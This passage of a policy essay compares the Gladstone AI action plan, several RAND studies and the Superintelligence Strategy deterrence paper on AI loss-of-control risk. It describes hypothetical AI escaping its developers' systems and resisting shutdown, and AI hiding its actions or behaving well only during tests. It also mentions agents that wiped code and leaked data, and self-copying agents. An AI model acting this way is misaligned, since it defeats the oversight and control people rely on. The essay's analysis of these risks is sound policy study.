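Since AGI did not exist, Gladstone AI relied partly on the opinions of people trying to build it. It asked experts at the leading laboratories for their personal estimates of the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" in 2024. The answers ranged from 4 to 20 percent, according to Egan's CNN article *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*. Gladstone AI warned that these estimates were informal and likely subject to significant bias.

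The estimates deserve little weight. Mowshowitz pointed out that "global and irreversible" is vague enough to include an election that AI helped to swing. If the question meant an incident with at least a thousand deaths or $200 billion in damage, his own estimate was near the lower end of the range. No such incident happened in 2024, but this hardly tests the estimates, because even someone who put the chance at 20 percent would have expected no incident.

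Most of the other evidence from the laboratories consists of anonymous remarks. One person said the open release of a particular next-generation model would be "horribly bad", because its powers of persuasion could "break democracy" if someone used it to interfere in elections. According to another account, one laboratory tested newly enhanced agents without monitoring or controls, although it did not understand their abilities well.

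Mowshowitz believed the general picture but thought the report failed to prove it. Its claim that the laboratories lack safeguards against loss of control relies on three people out of about 200, and a sceptic can reasonably assume that these were the three most worried. He wanted statistics, such as the share of staff who thought their own laboratory unprepared. He concluded that the report might help officials new to the subject but would not persuade an informed sceptic.

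Jeremie Harris told GZERO Media that Gladstone had sought out different groups, including people sceptical of AI risk, and had spoken to executives and to policy, safety and research staff. This is a fair answer about whom Gladstone interviewed, but it does not explain how Gladstone chose which remarks to print. After 200 conversations, it could at least have counted how many people held each view.

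### Five lines of effort

The action plan divides its proposals into five "lines of effort". The executive branch would begin with temporary measures, Congress would replace them with permanent law, and the United States would then try to extend the rules abroad. The last column of the table shows the main risk that each group of measures addresses.

| Line of effort | Main measures | Risk addressed |
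|---|---|---|
| 1. Interim safeguards (one to three years) | An AI Observatory to follow the field; temporary rules for developers; a task force to oversee them; controls on chips and other supplies | Rules for developers: both. Supply controls: mainly misuse |
| 2. Government capacity | Working groups, training for officials, warning signs, contingency plans | Both |
| 3. Safety research | Federal money for alignment research; safety and security standards | Research: mainly misalignment. Standards: both |
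| 4. Agency and law (four years and beyond) | Licensing of advanced AI; civil and criminal liability; emergency powers | Ban on the largest models: loss of control. Protection of weights: theft and misuse |
| 5. International extension | Safeguards in international law; an International AI Agency; supply controls with allies | Law and agency: both. Supply controls: mainly misuse |

Alignment research is the only measure that addresses misalignment at its source. The ban on training the largest models would work indirectly, by preventing anyone from building a system too capable to control. The measures on chips and weights mainly concern who gets the technology, and some are severe. TIME reported that the authors wanted the government to urgently consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with jail sentences for violators. The authors also suggested making chip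 export licences depend on built-in technology that shows whether someone is using the chips for a large training run. The new agency might even block research papers that make training more efficient, though the authors conceded this could harm American industry and prove unworkable.

The second line of effort is much less controversial. It includes scenario-based contingency plans, as well as indications and warning for incidents involving advanced AI and AGI. Indications and warning is the intelligence practice of monitoring a fixed list of signs that a threat is approaching. A plan for a rogue system that has spread through a network would be useful whether the cause was a misaligned goal or a hostile programmer, so officials could begin this work without settling the debate about misalignment.

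The emergency powers in the fourth line are more drastic. As Mowshowitz describes them, the government could suspend a company's licence, order it to stop particular activities or impose a general moratorium. A company could sue for its losses if the action later proved unjustified. Mowshowitz disliked the term "emergency powers" but wanted the government to be able to stop a company quickly.

### Compute thresholds and breakout timelines

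The proposed Frontier AI Systems Administration would sort models into tiers by the number of operations used to train them. In the plan's example, according to Mowshowitz, Tier 2 starts at 10²³ operations, Tier 3 at 10²⁴ and Tier 4 at 10²⁵. A Tier 2 model would move up to Tier 3 if it scored 70 percent on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test for AI models.

The top two tiers roughly match the report's two risks. Developers would have to protect the weights of a Tier 3 model because Gladstone AI thought a leak could irreversibly damage national security. Nobody would be allowed to train a Tier 4 model because Gladstone AI considered the risk of loss of control too high.

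Mowshowitz cites an estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations for OpenAI's GPT-4. That would put GPT-4 in Tier 4, so the example limit would have outlawed building a model that was already on sale. TIME described the limit as just above GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. The two accounts differ by only about a factor of two, but the difference determines whether the rule would have capped AI at its existing level or required a step back from it.

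Mowshowitz supported the tiers but thought the thresholds far too low, and he would have banned nothing below 10²⁷ operations. A co-author of the report replied beneath his essay that all the numbers were examples, meant only to show how a regulator could calculate consistent thresholds, and that the report said so in several places. Mowshowitz answered that people would treat any printed number as a proposal. He was probably right, since the same reply also corrected another commentator who had done so. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes a House bill that defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level at which Gladstone's example would have stopped training altogether.

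Gladstone AI chooses thresholds using what it calls AI breakout timelines. In nuclear diplomacy, breakout time is how long a country would need to produce enough material for a bomb. An AI breakout timeline is how long an actor would need to train a system from scratch to match the current state of the art. In the report's main example, regulators aim for a timeline of 18 months for a model equivalent to GPT-4, under worst-case assumptions.

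An actor who needs 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations within 18 months, or about 47 million seconds, must carry out about 4.4 × 10¹⁷ every second. A reader of Mowshowitz's essay assumed that an Nvidia H100 chip, rated at 989 trillion operations a second, delivers about a third of that in practice. On that assumption, about 1,300 chips would be enough, and 2,600 would finish in nine months. A regulator who wants 18 months of warning must therefore prevent any unlicensed group from running more than about 1,300 such chips together.

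Better algorithms would change this calculation. If researchers learn to train the same model with half the operations, 1,300 chips will need only nine months, and the regulator must halve the permitted number of chips to restore the original margin. The authors concede that such improvements could eventually make it impractical to control AI through computing power. Another reader of the essay added that a legal limit on operations would itself encourage researchers to develop more efficient algorithms.

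A breakout timeline is useful for planning against theft and misuse because it estimates how soon a rival or criminal group could catch up. Lengthening it would also delay a careless developer who starts from behind. But the timeline gives no warning about the leading laboratory, whose newest model may be the first that people cannot control. The survey ranks training as the least risky stage in a model's life, ordinary deployment as riskier, and continuous learning as the riskiest. The plan probably sets its strictest limit on training because training needs the most chips, and later changes to a model need too few for such a limit to work.

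### Objections to the plan and its authors

Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to ban training above a threshold. American policy at the time used thresholds to decide who had to report and follow additional rules, and he expected this to continue "absent some kind of exogenous shock". He also asked whether developers of open models would move to Europe. Gladstone AI expected the restriction on open models to be unpopular, and Edouard Harris told TIME that the team had spent a long time looking for ways around it. The team proposed it anyway because users can cheaply remove an open model's safeguards and nobody can undo a release.

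Allen has been right so far about the ban on training, but control over model releases has gone further than his description of policy suggested. *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI*, by the advocacy group ARI, describes "a de facto frontier AI licensing scheme" that emerged in June 2026, after the Trump administration effectively restricted deployment of some Anthropic models and asked OpenAI to withhold one temporarily.

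Joel Meyer, a former Homeland Security official who had led the creation of the department's first AI task force, criticised the plan on other grounds. In Nextgov's *Former DHS AI official comments on new extinction-level event study*, he called the risk of human extinction "quite alarmist" and opposed "onerous restrictions" on the most advanced AI. He argued that such restrictions would put the United States at a disadvantage because other countries were also developing AI. By then Meyer worked for Domino Data Lab, which sells AI software to government, so he had a commercial interest in light regulation. Yet when the interviewer asked how AI could destroy humanity, he named the same two dangers as Gladstone: AI weapons in the wrong hands and people losing control of advanced systems such as AGI.

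The action plan already addressed concerns about competition. According to Mowshowitz, Gladstone AI argued that its rules would leave most American AI work alone, and that better security would help the United States because a rival who steals a model benefits from American research without having to do it. Gladstone AI accepted that the remaining rules would have some drawbacks. Mowshowitz found this persuasive in principle but thought the example thresholds were low enough to drive development abroad, mostly to Britain and other friendly countries.

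He also asked why China would agree to the international part. The survey had argued that misalignment gives rivals a reason to cooperate, but the action plan calls for the United States and its allies to agree to control the supply of AI technology. A Chinese official could easily see this as an attempt to keep China behind, so the supply controls make it harder to get the cooperation on safety that Gladstone also wanted.

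Doubts about the authors' interests are partly justified. Gladstone sells briefings to government employees, and the plan recommends that the government spend heavily on educating officials about AI. Beall had left the company by the day of publication, when he launched Americans for AI Safety, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise unlimited sums), to get AI safety legislation passed by the end of 2024. The Harris brothers replied that their start-up background shows they have the industry's interests at heart. Jeremie Harris also told VentureBeat that they founded Gladstone to give the government advice independent of large technology companies and ideologically biased groups. The firm's commercial interest may explain the recommendation on education, but it does not easily explain the proposed ban on training, which would anger the industry and bring Gladstone no obvious income.

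### What the department and the authors did next

A State Department official confirmed to CNN that the department had commissioned the report but stressed that it did not represent the government's views. A White House spokesperson pointed to President Biden's executive order on AI and said the administration would urge Congress to pass bipartisan legislation. Neither endorsed any of Gladstone's recommendations. The study was supposed to help the bureau decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. When TIME asked whether the bureau had decided to add it, the department did not respond, so the public still did not know the outcome when the report appeared.

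News coverage also changed the emphasis. The executive summary used the language of WMD and mentioned human extinction only in a footnote, but TIME, CNN and Nextgov all put "extinction-level", a phrase from the full report, in their headlines. This emphasis was a distraction in Meyer's interview, much of which was about whether AI could really end humanity. The bureau did not need to answer that question to write a contingency plan.

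Jeremie Harris thought that officials had become harder to persuade by then. He told VentureBeat that before ChatGPT, almost any policymaker would take safety researchers' warnings seriously if someone explained them clearly, though few knew what to do about them. Afterwards, opinion polarised between lobbying for light regulation and calls for a complete halt. Harris was describing his own briefings as a consultant, and the warnings were easier to accept before anyone was asking officials to restrict a popular product.

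Mowshowitz, by contrast, wrote that almost all security officials can imagine only specific, tangible scenarios, and that many need a foreign human enemy in the story. He therefore advised people to emphasise such threats to officials, even though he believed that most of the danger lay in controlling AI itself. If he is right, officials would accept the half of Gladstone's report on weaponization more readily than the half on loss of control. His advice also carries a risk, since an official persuaded by the threat of foreign theft may secure the model's weights and consider the problem solved.

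In June 2024, Gladstone announced a series of congressional briefings and a policy guide for legislators, drawing on its action plan, and asked them to explore licensing, liability and whistleblower protection (Gladstone AI, 2024). In the same announcement, it described itself as the first company to deliver a GPT-4-powered application to the US Air Force.

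## RAND's studies of AGI strategy and extinction risk

Gladstone AI wanted officials to accept that loss of control could kill on the scale of a nuclear weapon, and to restrict the industry on that basis. Researchers at RAND asked officials to accept much less. In 2025 Jim Mitre and Joel Predd listed AI that acts on its own as one of five problems AGI might bring. The same year, Michael Vermeer and two colleagues studied whether AI could cause human extinction, starting from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a convincing way for it to do so. In 2026 Brian Jackson set extinction aside and wrote about the damage from frequent, smaller AI accidents. All of them treated loss of control as one uncertainty among several, and as something a government can prepare for without first deciding how likely it is.

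### RAND's status and funding

RAND began as a joint project of the US Air Force and the Douglas Aircraft Company and became an independent nonprofit in May 1948, according to the encyclopedia entry *RAND Corporation*. It is probably best known for its Cold War research on nuclear strategy. It does contract research for government departments, but its staff also propose their own studies, so a RAND report may not have been requested by any official.

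*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) has the clearest funding statement. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of Artificial General Intelligence initiated the study and paid for it with RAND's operating income and gifts from supporters. RAND names seven donors, including Good Ventures, Longview, Founders Pledge and Coefficient Giving, and says they have no influence over its findings. No government paid for the study directly, although some of RAND's operating income presumably comes from government contracts.

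Vermeer writes that he proposed the extinction project himself, but he does not say who paid for it. Mitre presented the five problems to the Senate in written testimony. He named no client, and he noted that the opinions were his alone and that testimony is not a RAND research publication. This is good evidence that RAND's researchers chose these questions, but there is little evidence that any agency was waiting for the answers.

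The government did pay for a related study, RAND (2024), which assessed global catastrophic risks for the Department of Homeland Security. It covered AI and five other hazards, which RAND's newsletter *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024) lists as asteroid and comet impacts, sudden and severe climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. Emily Lathrop worked on the part about AI and Alvin Moon on the part about nuclear war, and both then joined Vermeer's extinction project.

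### Five problems that AGI might bring

Mitre and Predd published their paper in February 2025. A month later Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, summarised it for the cybersecurity subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee. He asked the senators what the government would do if an AI company announced a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of human programmers. He then set out five problems:

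1. Wonder weapons. AGI might suddenly give one country a decisive advantage, such as a cyberattack so thorough that the victim cannot strike back.
2. Systemic shifts. AGI might change what makes a country powerful, for example by favouring large numbers of weapons over precise ones, or forces that hide over forces that search.
3. Empowered nonexperts. AGI might act as a "malicious mentor" that explains to an amateur how to develop a dangerous weapon.
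4. Artificial entities. AGI might become autonomous enough to count as an actor in world affairs.
5. Instability. Countries racing for AGI might misjudge one another and start the war they hoped to deter.

Mitre treats loss of control as part of the problem of artificial entities and describes it in stages. He imagines an AGI with advanced programming skills that escapes the computers where its developers meant to keep it and operates across the internet, making decisions with far-reaching consequences. It may also be misaligned and do harm that nobody intended. In the extreme case, its objectives lead it to resist being switched off. Mitre uses "loss of control" only for this last stage, and cites the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's 2023 Senate testimony.

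Mitre calls the AGI an actor, which lets threat analysts ask about its aims and means as they would for any adversary. His usage is narrow because it covers only an AGI that has already escaped oversight and is acting beyond human control across the internet, whether or not anyone has tried to switch it off. All five problems on the list concern AGI, so the list would leave out a much less capable system that spreads through a hospital network.

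Mitre neither ranked the five problems nor gave any of them a probability. Three concern competition between states, one concerns misuse, and one concerns an AI that people cannot control. The press gave loss of control less attention than Mitre did. The Washington Times (2025), for example, opened its report on the testimony with the warning about "wonder weapons" in cyberspace.

Mitre also stressed in a June 2025 talk that progress on one problem could make another worse, according to NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). If the United States delayed an AGI project by six months to test it for misalignment, it would lower the risk that the AGI escapes control, but a rival might use that time to build the wonder weapon first. Skipping the tests would have the opposite effect on both risks.

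This is one reason why Mitre and Predd want strategies that hold up under uncertainty. The other is that they doubt anyone can forecast AGI well. Mitre told the senators that the pace of progress is "hotly debated", and his paper with Predd, *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, calls the threshold of AGI unknown and "potentially unknowable". A government that waits for proof that AGI has arrived may therefore wait too long, while one that relies on a single forecast may prepare for the wrong problem. For instance, a strategy that sacrifices everything else to reach AGI first makes sense if the winner gets a decisive weapon. It makes much less sense if the advantage goes to whichever military adopts AGI best, which Mitre thinks the history of military innovation suggests. A robust strategy would do tolerably well in either case.

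Mitre suggested that the Senate use the five problems as a checklist for judging the National Defense Strategy, which the Pentagon was then starting to write. This was shrewd because a planner can check whether a document covers artificial entities without believing that they are likely. But a checklist doesn't show how much to spend on each item, and his testimony contains no specific measure for containing an AGI that has escaped control.

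### Working backwards from extinction

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines what would have to happen for AI to cause human extinction. Vermeer explains the method in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and his colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, were sceptical about AI extinction. They also doubted that policymakers could do much with the usual forecasts, which often put the chance of extinction by 2100 between 0 and 10 percent. So they studied whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try.

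The RAND researchers hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. A single convincing scenario would refute this hypothesis. They counted only the death of every human being as extinction, so a global catastrophe or the collapse of society did not qualify. They then examined how an AI might exploit nuclear war, pathogens and climate change, three dangers that people already fear.

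The team judged extinction by nuclear war implausible, even assuming that an AI could somehow launch all of the more than 12,000 warheads held by nine countries. The explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would be cataclysmic but most likely leave survivors. There are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland, and even the worst choice of targets would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs.

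The team could not rule out human extinction from a pandemic. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand survivors might be enough to eventually restore the species. The team thought an engineered disease could probably kill an even larger share. The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves, which the AI would have to reach in some other way.

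The team also judged that ordinary climate change would fall short of extinction, since people would move to whatever regions remained habitable, even the poles. But some industrial gases warm the planet far more strongly than carbon dioxide and persist for centuries. If an AI had them produced on a vast scale and evaded international monitoring, it could in principle leave people nowhere to live, so the team left this possibility open too.

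Vermeer's team concluded that, in all these scenarios, an AI would have to do four things to cause human extinction and would fail if it could not do any one of them. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, both persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing for long enough, and keep operating after society had collapsed, because killing the last survivors would take further action.

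Vermeer writes that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, yet he also thinks someone might unintentionally create an AI with all four capabilities. These claims are compatible because even a system built unintentionally would have to pursue extinction deliberately. Although his team had set out to defend the opposite view, he concludes that it is "not absurd" to say AI could kill everyone, which is still far from predicting that it will.

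He opposes shutting down AI development, arguing that this makes sense only to people who care little about the benefits. But someone who values the benefits highly might still accept a delay if it reduced the danger enough, and there are many policies between a shutdown and no restriction. He also recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, limiting the most potent greenhouse gases, improving pandemic surveillance, and researching AI safety. These recommendations are easier to accept, since most would be worthwhile even if AI never threatened anyone.

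### What the extinction method leaves out

Online critics were not reassured by RAND's finding that one nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. A more sympathetic reader replied that RAND had deliberately limited its question to extinction. That is a fair defence of the researchers, but an official who reads only the conclusion may take "not an extinction risk" to mean "not a serious risk". A nuclear war started by an AI would be about the worst event a defence department could plan for, yet it counts as a negative result under the extinction test. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) did tell readers that AI could still cause "considerable devastation" if people gave it access to critical systems and power to make decisions.

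The test also excludes a permanent loss of control that people survive. Under the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, being unable to remove AI systems from the power grid, the banks and the armed forces would be a severe loss of control even if the systems killed no one.

RAND and Gladstone disagree more deeply about intent. Vermeer's team holds that an AI would need to have extinction as an objective, whereas Gladstone's survey had predicted destruction as a side effect. RAND's requirement is convincing for a short catastrophe such as a war or an epidemic, because scattered survivors recover unless something pursues them. It is less convincing for a lasting change to the environment. People have driven many animal species to extinction by farming the land those animals lived on. An AI that altered the atmosphere for its own purposes, with no concern for humans, might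 likewise cause extinction without aiming to.

Another limit is that the analysis covers only three known dangers. This let Vermeer's team make claims that anyone can check, such as those about warheads or farmland, and avoid claims about weapons that do not exist, which it had no way to check. But an AI far better than people at science might find a method that no three researchers would think of, so failing to describe a route to extinction is only modest evidence that none exists.

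Listing four requirements can also make the danger look smaller than it is, although the team did not multiply probabilities. If each requirement had an independent 10 percent chance of being met, the chance of all four being met would be 1 in 10,000. But they are probably not independent. An AI that is very good at persuasion can get people to hand over the physical systems, and one that plans well is likely to hide well too. If one advance in capability met all four requirements, the combined chance could be close to 10 percent.

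RAND's list does, however, give officials something to watch for. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported that, according to the international safety report, existing systems could not cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. RAND's list also includes hiding actions and gaining access to real-world systems. Axios added that some recent AI agents had nevertheless acted autonomously and maliciously.

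Operating without people still looks like the hardest of the four, but it depends on robotics. In a separate paper on robotics, RAND raised the possibility that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from embodying hostile AI, though it expected robots to do more good than harm in most settings. Moon has since co-written *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), which derives three indicators of AI risk from mathematical models of populations and ecosystems.

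### Jackson's case for preparing for ordinary AI accidents

Jackson takes his main idea from Charles Perrow, a sociologist who argued that accidents are inevitable in systems where parts fail in combinations nobody foresaw and the trouble spreads before anyone can work out what is wrong. In Perrow's illustration, one failure starts a fire and another silences the fire alarm. Companies are now adding fast, unpredictable AI agents to such systems. Jackson therefore expects "normal AI accidents" to continue even if developers try hard to prevent them, and he cites agents that have already wiped companies' code and leaked sensitive information.

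In earlier work with David Frelinger, Jackson described plausible AI incidents costing from millions of dollars to billions or more. He compares them to the CrowdStrike failure of 2024, when a faulty software update crashed Windows computers worldwide and cost an estimated $13 billion. An AI incident on that scale would count as bounded loss of control under Apollo Research's scheme if people struggled to contain it, but Jackson would place it well below a national catastrophe.

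He addresses governments that think of AI as a race. Following other RAND researchers, he distinguishes five races: to develop AGI, to adopt AI across the economy, to dominate the global AI market, to gain military power from AI, and to avoid a race to the bottom in safety. He thinks reaching AGI first only begins a longer contest, whose outcome depends on the benefits a country gets from AI over the following years minus the harm from accidents.

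Jackson illustrates this with a runner-up that gets advanced AI later than the winner but has 5 percent lower costs. In an invented example, AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year. The winner's costs are 90, leaving it 10, and the runner-up's are 85.5, leaving it 14.5. If the runner-up starts five years late, it overtakes the winner's total about 16 years after the winner began. If accidents cost the winner 103 a year, the winner loses 3 every year while the runner-up gains a little over 2.

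But the result depends heavily on losses from accidents being close to the benefits. If accidents reduce the winner's annual benefits by only 20, the winner keeps 80 and the runner-up 81, and the runner-up needs about 400 years to catch up. Jackson accepts that resilience matters less when accidents do little damage, which he considers the likely best case given experience so far. His argument about national advantage is therefore strongest in futures where AI has already done enormous damage.

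Jackson treats milder degrees of loss of control as a security cost, though the phrase appears only in the title of a study he cites, on emergency planning by Somani and colleagues. His list of risks includes AI systems that deliberately disrupt infrastructure "to secure more power for themselves", which is clearly loss of control. He counts such incidents as costs if they fall short of catastrophe, along with criminal misuse, honest mistakes and unrest over lost jobs. He leaves extinction and global destruction out of the calculation, but warns readers not to take this as a reason to ignore them. He adds that moderately severe accidents could be steps towards the extreme ones, and a chance to prepare early.

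Jackson suggests that companies limit what an AI agent may do and how fast it may do it, so that a mistaken agent cannot place thousands of orders for one part. Electricity suppliers could keep the ability to run the grid manually. Data centres could develop ways to stop one customer's AI without cutting off the others, and state governments could check in advance whether they have the authority to order this. Most of these measures help whether the culprit is a criminal, a foreign state or an AI acting alone. Jackson counts this as a major advantage because in an emergency nobody may know which it is.

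The accident model fits loss of control less well once an AI works against its overseers. A spending limit stops a confused agent, but a capable one trying to exceed it may look for another account. Manual controls are more reliable because they do not depend on the AI behaving predictably. Adding up losses and benefits is also a problem, because a company can earn back the money it loses in an accident, but no later benefit makes up for people permanently losing control. Jackson avoids this difficulty by setting the irreversible cases aside, so a government cannot use his method to decide how much to spend on preventing them.

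### What this approach gains and gives up with sceptical officials

An official who thinks rogue AI is science fiction can still accept much of this work, because the government would not have wasted its money even if loss of control never happened. Mitre asks for loss of control to be included on a checklist, Vermeer recommends pandemic surveillance, and Jackson wants power companies to keep their manual controls. Jackson also claims that many of his measures would not slow AI development, which removes the objection Gladstone met most often.

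Vermeer's scepticism also helps, because officials who discount warnings from people who already feared AI may listen to a researcher who expected to dismiss the danger and found that he could not. RAND also has long experience of discussing nuclear war with the government in terms of plans and quantities. Vermeer and Predd later helped design an exercise about a robot insurgency, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), in which participants played the president's senior security advisers.

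A strategy meant to work in many futures favours measures that are useful in most of them, such as backups and limits on access. The drawback is that it makes other important work easy to postpone, such as research into whether a model behaves well only during tests, which matters mainly if AI deceives its developers. Vermeer keeps safety research on his list because he expects it to reduce smaller harms as well, but someone who thinks misalignment is the central danger would fund it first.

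A Senate subcommittee was willing to hear Mitre testify about AI that escapes control when it came fourth in a list of five, but the testimony does not show that the senators would have funded work on it ahead of the other four. Strategists have continued to disagree about priorities, and in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) were still trying to turn "polarized debates" into concrete plans.

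## The 2025 Superintelligence Strategy paper and deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. They wrote it for security readers, and no government commissioned it. Hendrycks founded and directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. Schmidt had chaired the 2021 commission, and Wang then ran Scale AI, the AI data company he had founded. They mainly argue that countries will sabotage any rival project that comes close to superintelligence, and that fear of sabotage can stop anyone from racing to build it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

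To reach officials, the authors summarised the paper in an op-ed for Time, and Hendrycks explained it on a podcast from Lawfare, a publication on national security law. The advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety urged policymakers to implement the strategy. RAND's Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, calls MAIM probably the most widely discussed proposal of its kind. That is good evidence that strategists debated it, but little evidence of whether any government adopted it.

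### Three threats and a three-part answer

"Superintelligence Strategy" sorts the dangers of advanced AI into strategic competition, terrorism and loss of control. On strategic competition, Hendrycks and his co-authors expect countries' wealth and military power to depend on AI. If AI can do most kinds of work, a country's stock of AI chips will matter as much as its labour force does now. If only one country had superintelligence, it might also develop weapons that undermine nuclear deterrence. The terrorism category covers small groups that use AI to engineer a virus or attack a power grid, which now takes rare skills.

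*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a combination of deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Deterrence applies to rival great powers, which can threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. Nonproliferation is aimed at terrorists and other rogue actors. Governments would track AI chips much as they track fissile material, protect model weights from theft, and encourage companies to build in safeguards against malicious use. Competitiveness covers measures to keep a country strong, such as making chips at home, building drones and admitting more foreign AI scientists.

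Gladstone AI had already proposed many of the paper's nonproliferation measures. But Gladstone wanted a law to stop American companies from training models too capable to control, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues rely largely on foreign rivals to prevent a reckless attempt at superintelligence.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues for this combination over three simpler strategies. It rejects a hands-off policy because no government concerned with security could defend it. It objects that a moratorium would require a reliable way to verify that other countries had stopped. The United States might pursue a monopoly through a secret programme like the Manhattan Project, but the paper argues that such a programme would be impossible to hide and would provoke hostile countermeasures. Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, thought the paper was too pessimistic about a monopoly,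 since rivals might not take superintelligence seriously enough to risk a war over it.

### How the paper describes loss of control

The passage on loss of control is short and describes three ways in which it could happen:

- **Erosion of control.** People hand over more and more decisions because anyone who does not use AI to the full falls behind. They may keep nominal authority but can no longer exercise it.
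- **Unleashed AI agents.** Someone releases a capable agent without safeguards. Once it copies itself and gathers resources, removing it could cost more than a society is willing to pay.
- **Intelligence recursion.** AI systems do AI research entirely on their own, and each generation builds the next.

This is broader than Gladstone's definition because it includes the voluntary surrender of control, which Mowshowitz had found missing from Gladstone's. He called the new passage excellent given its length.

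Recursion matters most to the rest of the argument. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term only for fully autonomous research, not for today's AI-assisted research. They imagine a developer running 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at a hundred times human speed. Even if progress became only ten times faster, a decade of development would take one year. People would struggle to understand each new system before its successor replaced it, and might have no chance to go back to a safer one.

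The same process could give one country an overwhelming lead, so governments would be tempted to start it despite the danger. "Superintelligence Strategy" predicts that officials who feared falling behind a rival might accept a 10 percent or greater risk of losing control. Competition between states can therefore lead to loss of control, as the 2021 commission had also recognised.

Different parts of the strategy address each route. Nonproliferation makes it harder for a careless or malicious person to obtain an agent capable enough to be dangerous if released. Deterrence is meant to stop a rival's recursion. For erosion of control, the paper offers mainly legal rules. An AI agent would owe the public reasonable care, owe the person it works for a further duty of care, and have a duty not to lie. The paper would also discourage other AI systems from doing business with an agent outside human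 control.

Superintelligence Strategy has a weaker answer to erosion than to the other two problems, partly because its competitiveness proposals undermine that answer. A government that adopts AI quickly across its economy and armed forces to avoid falling behind is giving in to the same pressure that, according to the paper, causes the gradual surrender of control.

"Superintelligence Strategy" also discusses technical safeguards for both today's systems and a future recursion. It treats research on making current AI follow instructions as a manageable technical problem, but classes control of superintelligence as a "wicked" problem, one that changes as people work on it and has no final solution. Mowshowitz doubted that the proposed safeguards would be sufficient for a recursion. He added, fairly, that good answers, if they existed, would be a reason to go ahead with superintelligence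 rather than deter it. MAIM is partly a way to gain time to find such answers.

### Why a rival would sabotage the project

The Center for AI Safety summarizes the argument in its *AI Safety Newsletter #49*. A country that builds superintelligence can undermine its rivals' security if it keeps control of it, and endangers every country if it loses control. Rivals are in danger either way, so they have a reason to stop the project before it succeeds.

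They would also have the means, which Hendrycks and colleagues describe as a ladder of options that begins with espionage and hidden interference in a training run, continues with open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and ends with missile strikes. Because a rival could take the first of these steps at any time, the authors claim that MAIM already describes the situation of the leading AI powers. Their recommendations are intended to make that situation more stable.

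An illustration with invented numbers helps to show how much the argument depends on misalignment. Suppose a rival loses 60 if the builder keeps control of a superintelligence and 100 if the builder loses control. The first loss is smaller because the rival's people might survive under a foreign power that dominated them. If *p* is the probability that the builder loses control, the rival's expected loss is:

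100*p* + 60(1 − *p*)

The expected loss is 60 when *p* is 0, 80 when *p* is 0.5 and 100 when *p* is 1. An official who thinks rogue AI is science fiction will set *p* at 0 but still expects a loss of 60, which is a reason to stop the project. A colleague who is certain that the builder will lose control expects a loss of 100 and reaches the same conclusion. The two can agree on a policy without settling how likely loss of control is, a question that Gladstone had to argue at length.

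So far the example assumes that the project is certain to produce superintelligence and that sabotage is free. Let *q* be the probability that the project would succeed if nobody interfered, and *c* the cost of sabotage to the rival, including any retaliation. If sabotage always works, it is worthwhile only when:

*q*(60 + 40*p*) > *c*

The table shows how likely success must be before the rival has a reason to attack.

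| Cost of sabotage (*c*) | Builder sure to keep control (*p* = 0) | Even chance (*p* = 0.5) | Builder sure to lose control (*p* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, such as a hidden cyberattack | above 33% | above 25% | above 20% |
| 45, such as open sabotage | above 75% | above 56% | above 45% |
| 70, such as a missile strike that risks war | never | above 88% | above 70% |

A rival that puts the chance of superintelligence at 10 percent should leave the project alone in every case, however much it fears loss of control. The argument is independent of misalignment only while sabotage would bring the rival fairly small losses. If sabotage would bring a loss of 70, a rival that expects the builder to keep control has no reason to attack even if success is certain, because it would lose only 60 by doing nothing.

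Sabotage may also fail or only delay the project. If it removes half the danger, every threshold in the table doubles. For the official with *p* at 0, even a hidden cyberattack would then make sense only if superintelligence were more than 67 percent likely.

### Visibility, red lines and speed

A country can sabotage only projects it knows about. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that reliable observation is harder than the MAIM paper acknowledges. He also warns that a sudden jump in capability could catch other countries off guard. Large training runs need data centres that are difficult to hide, but a reader of Mowshowitz's essay pointed out that some major advances have come from fine-tuning and better prompting, which leave no comparable trace.

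Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, his colleague at the Center for AI Safety, answered the critics in September 2025 in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame that risk on the race to build superintelligence, a race they say would be dangerous with or without their proposals. They want governments to verify the location of chips and use AI to help inspect data centres.

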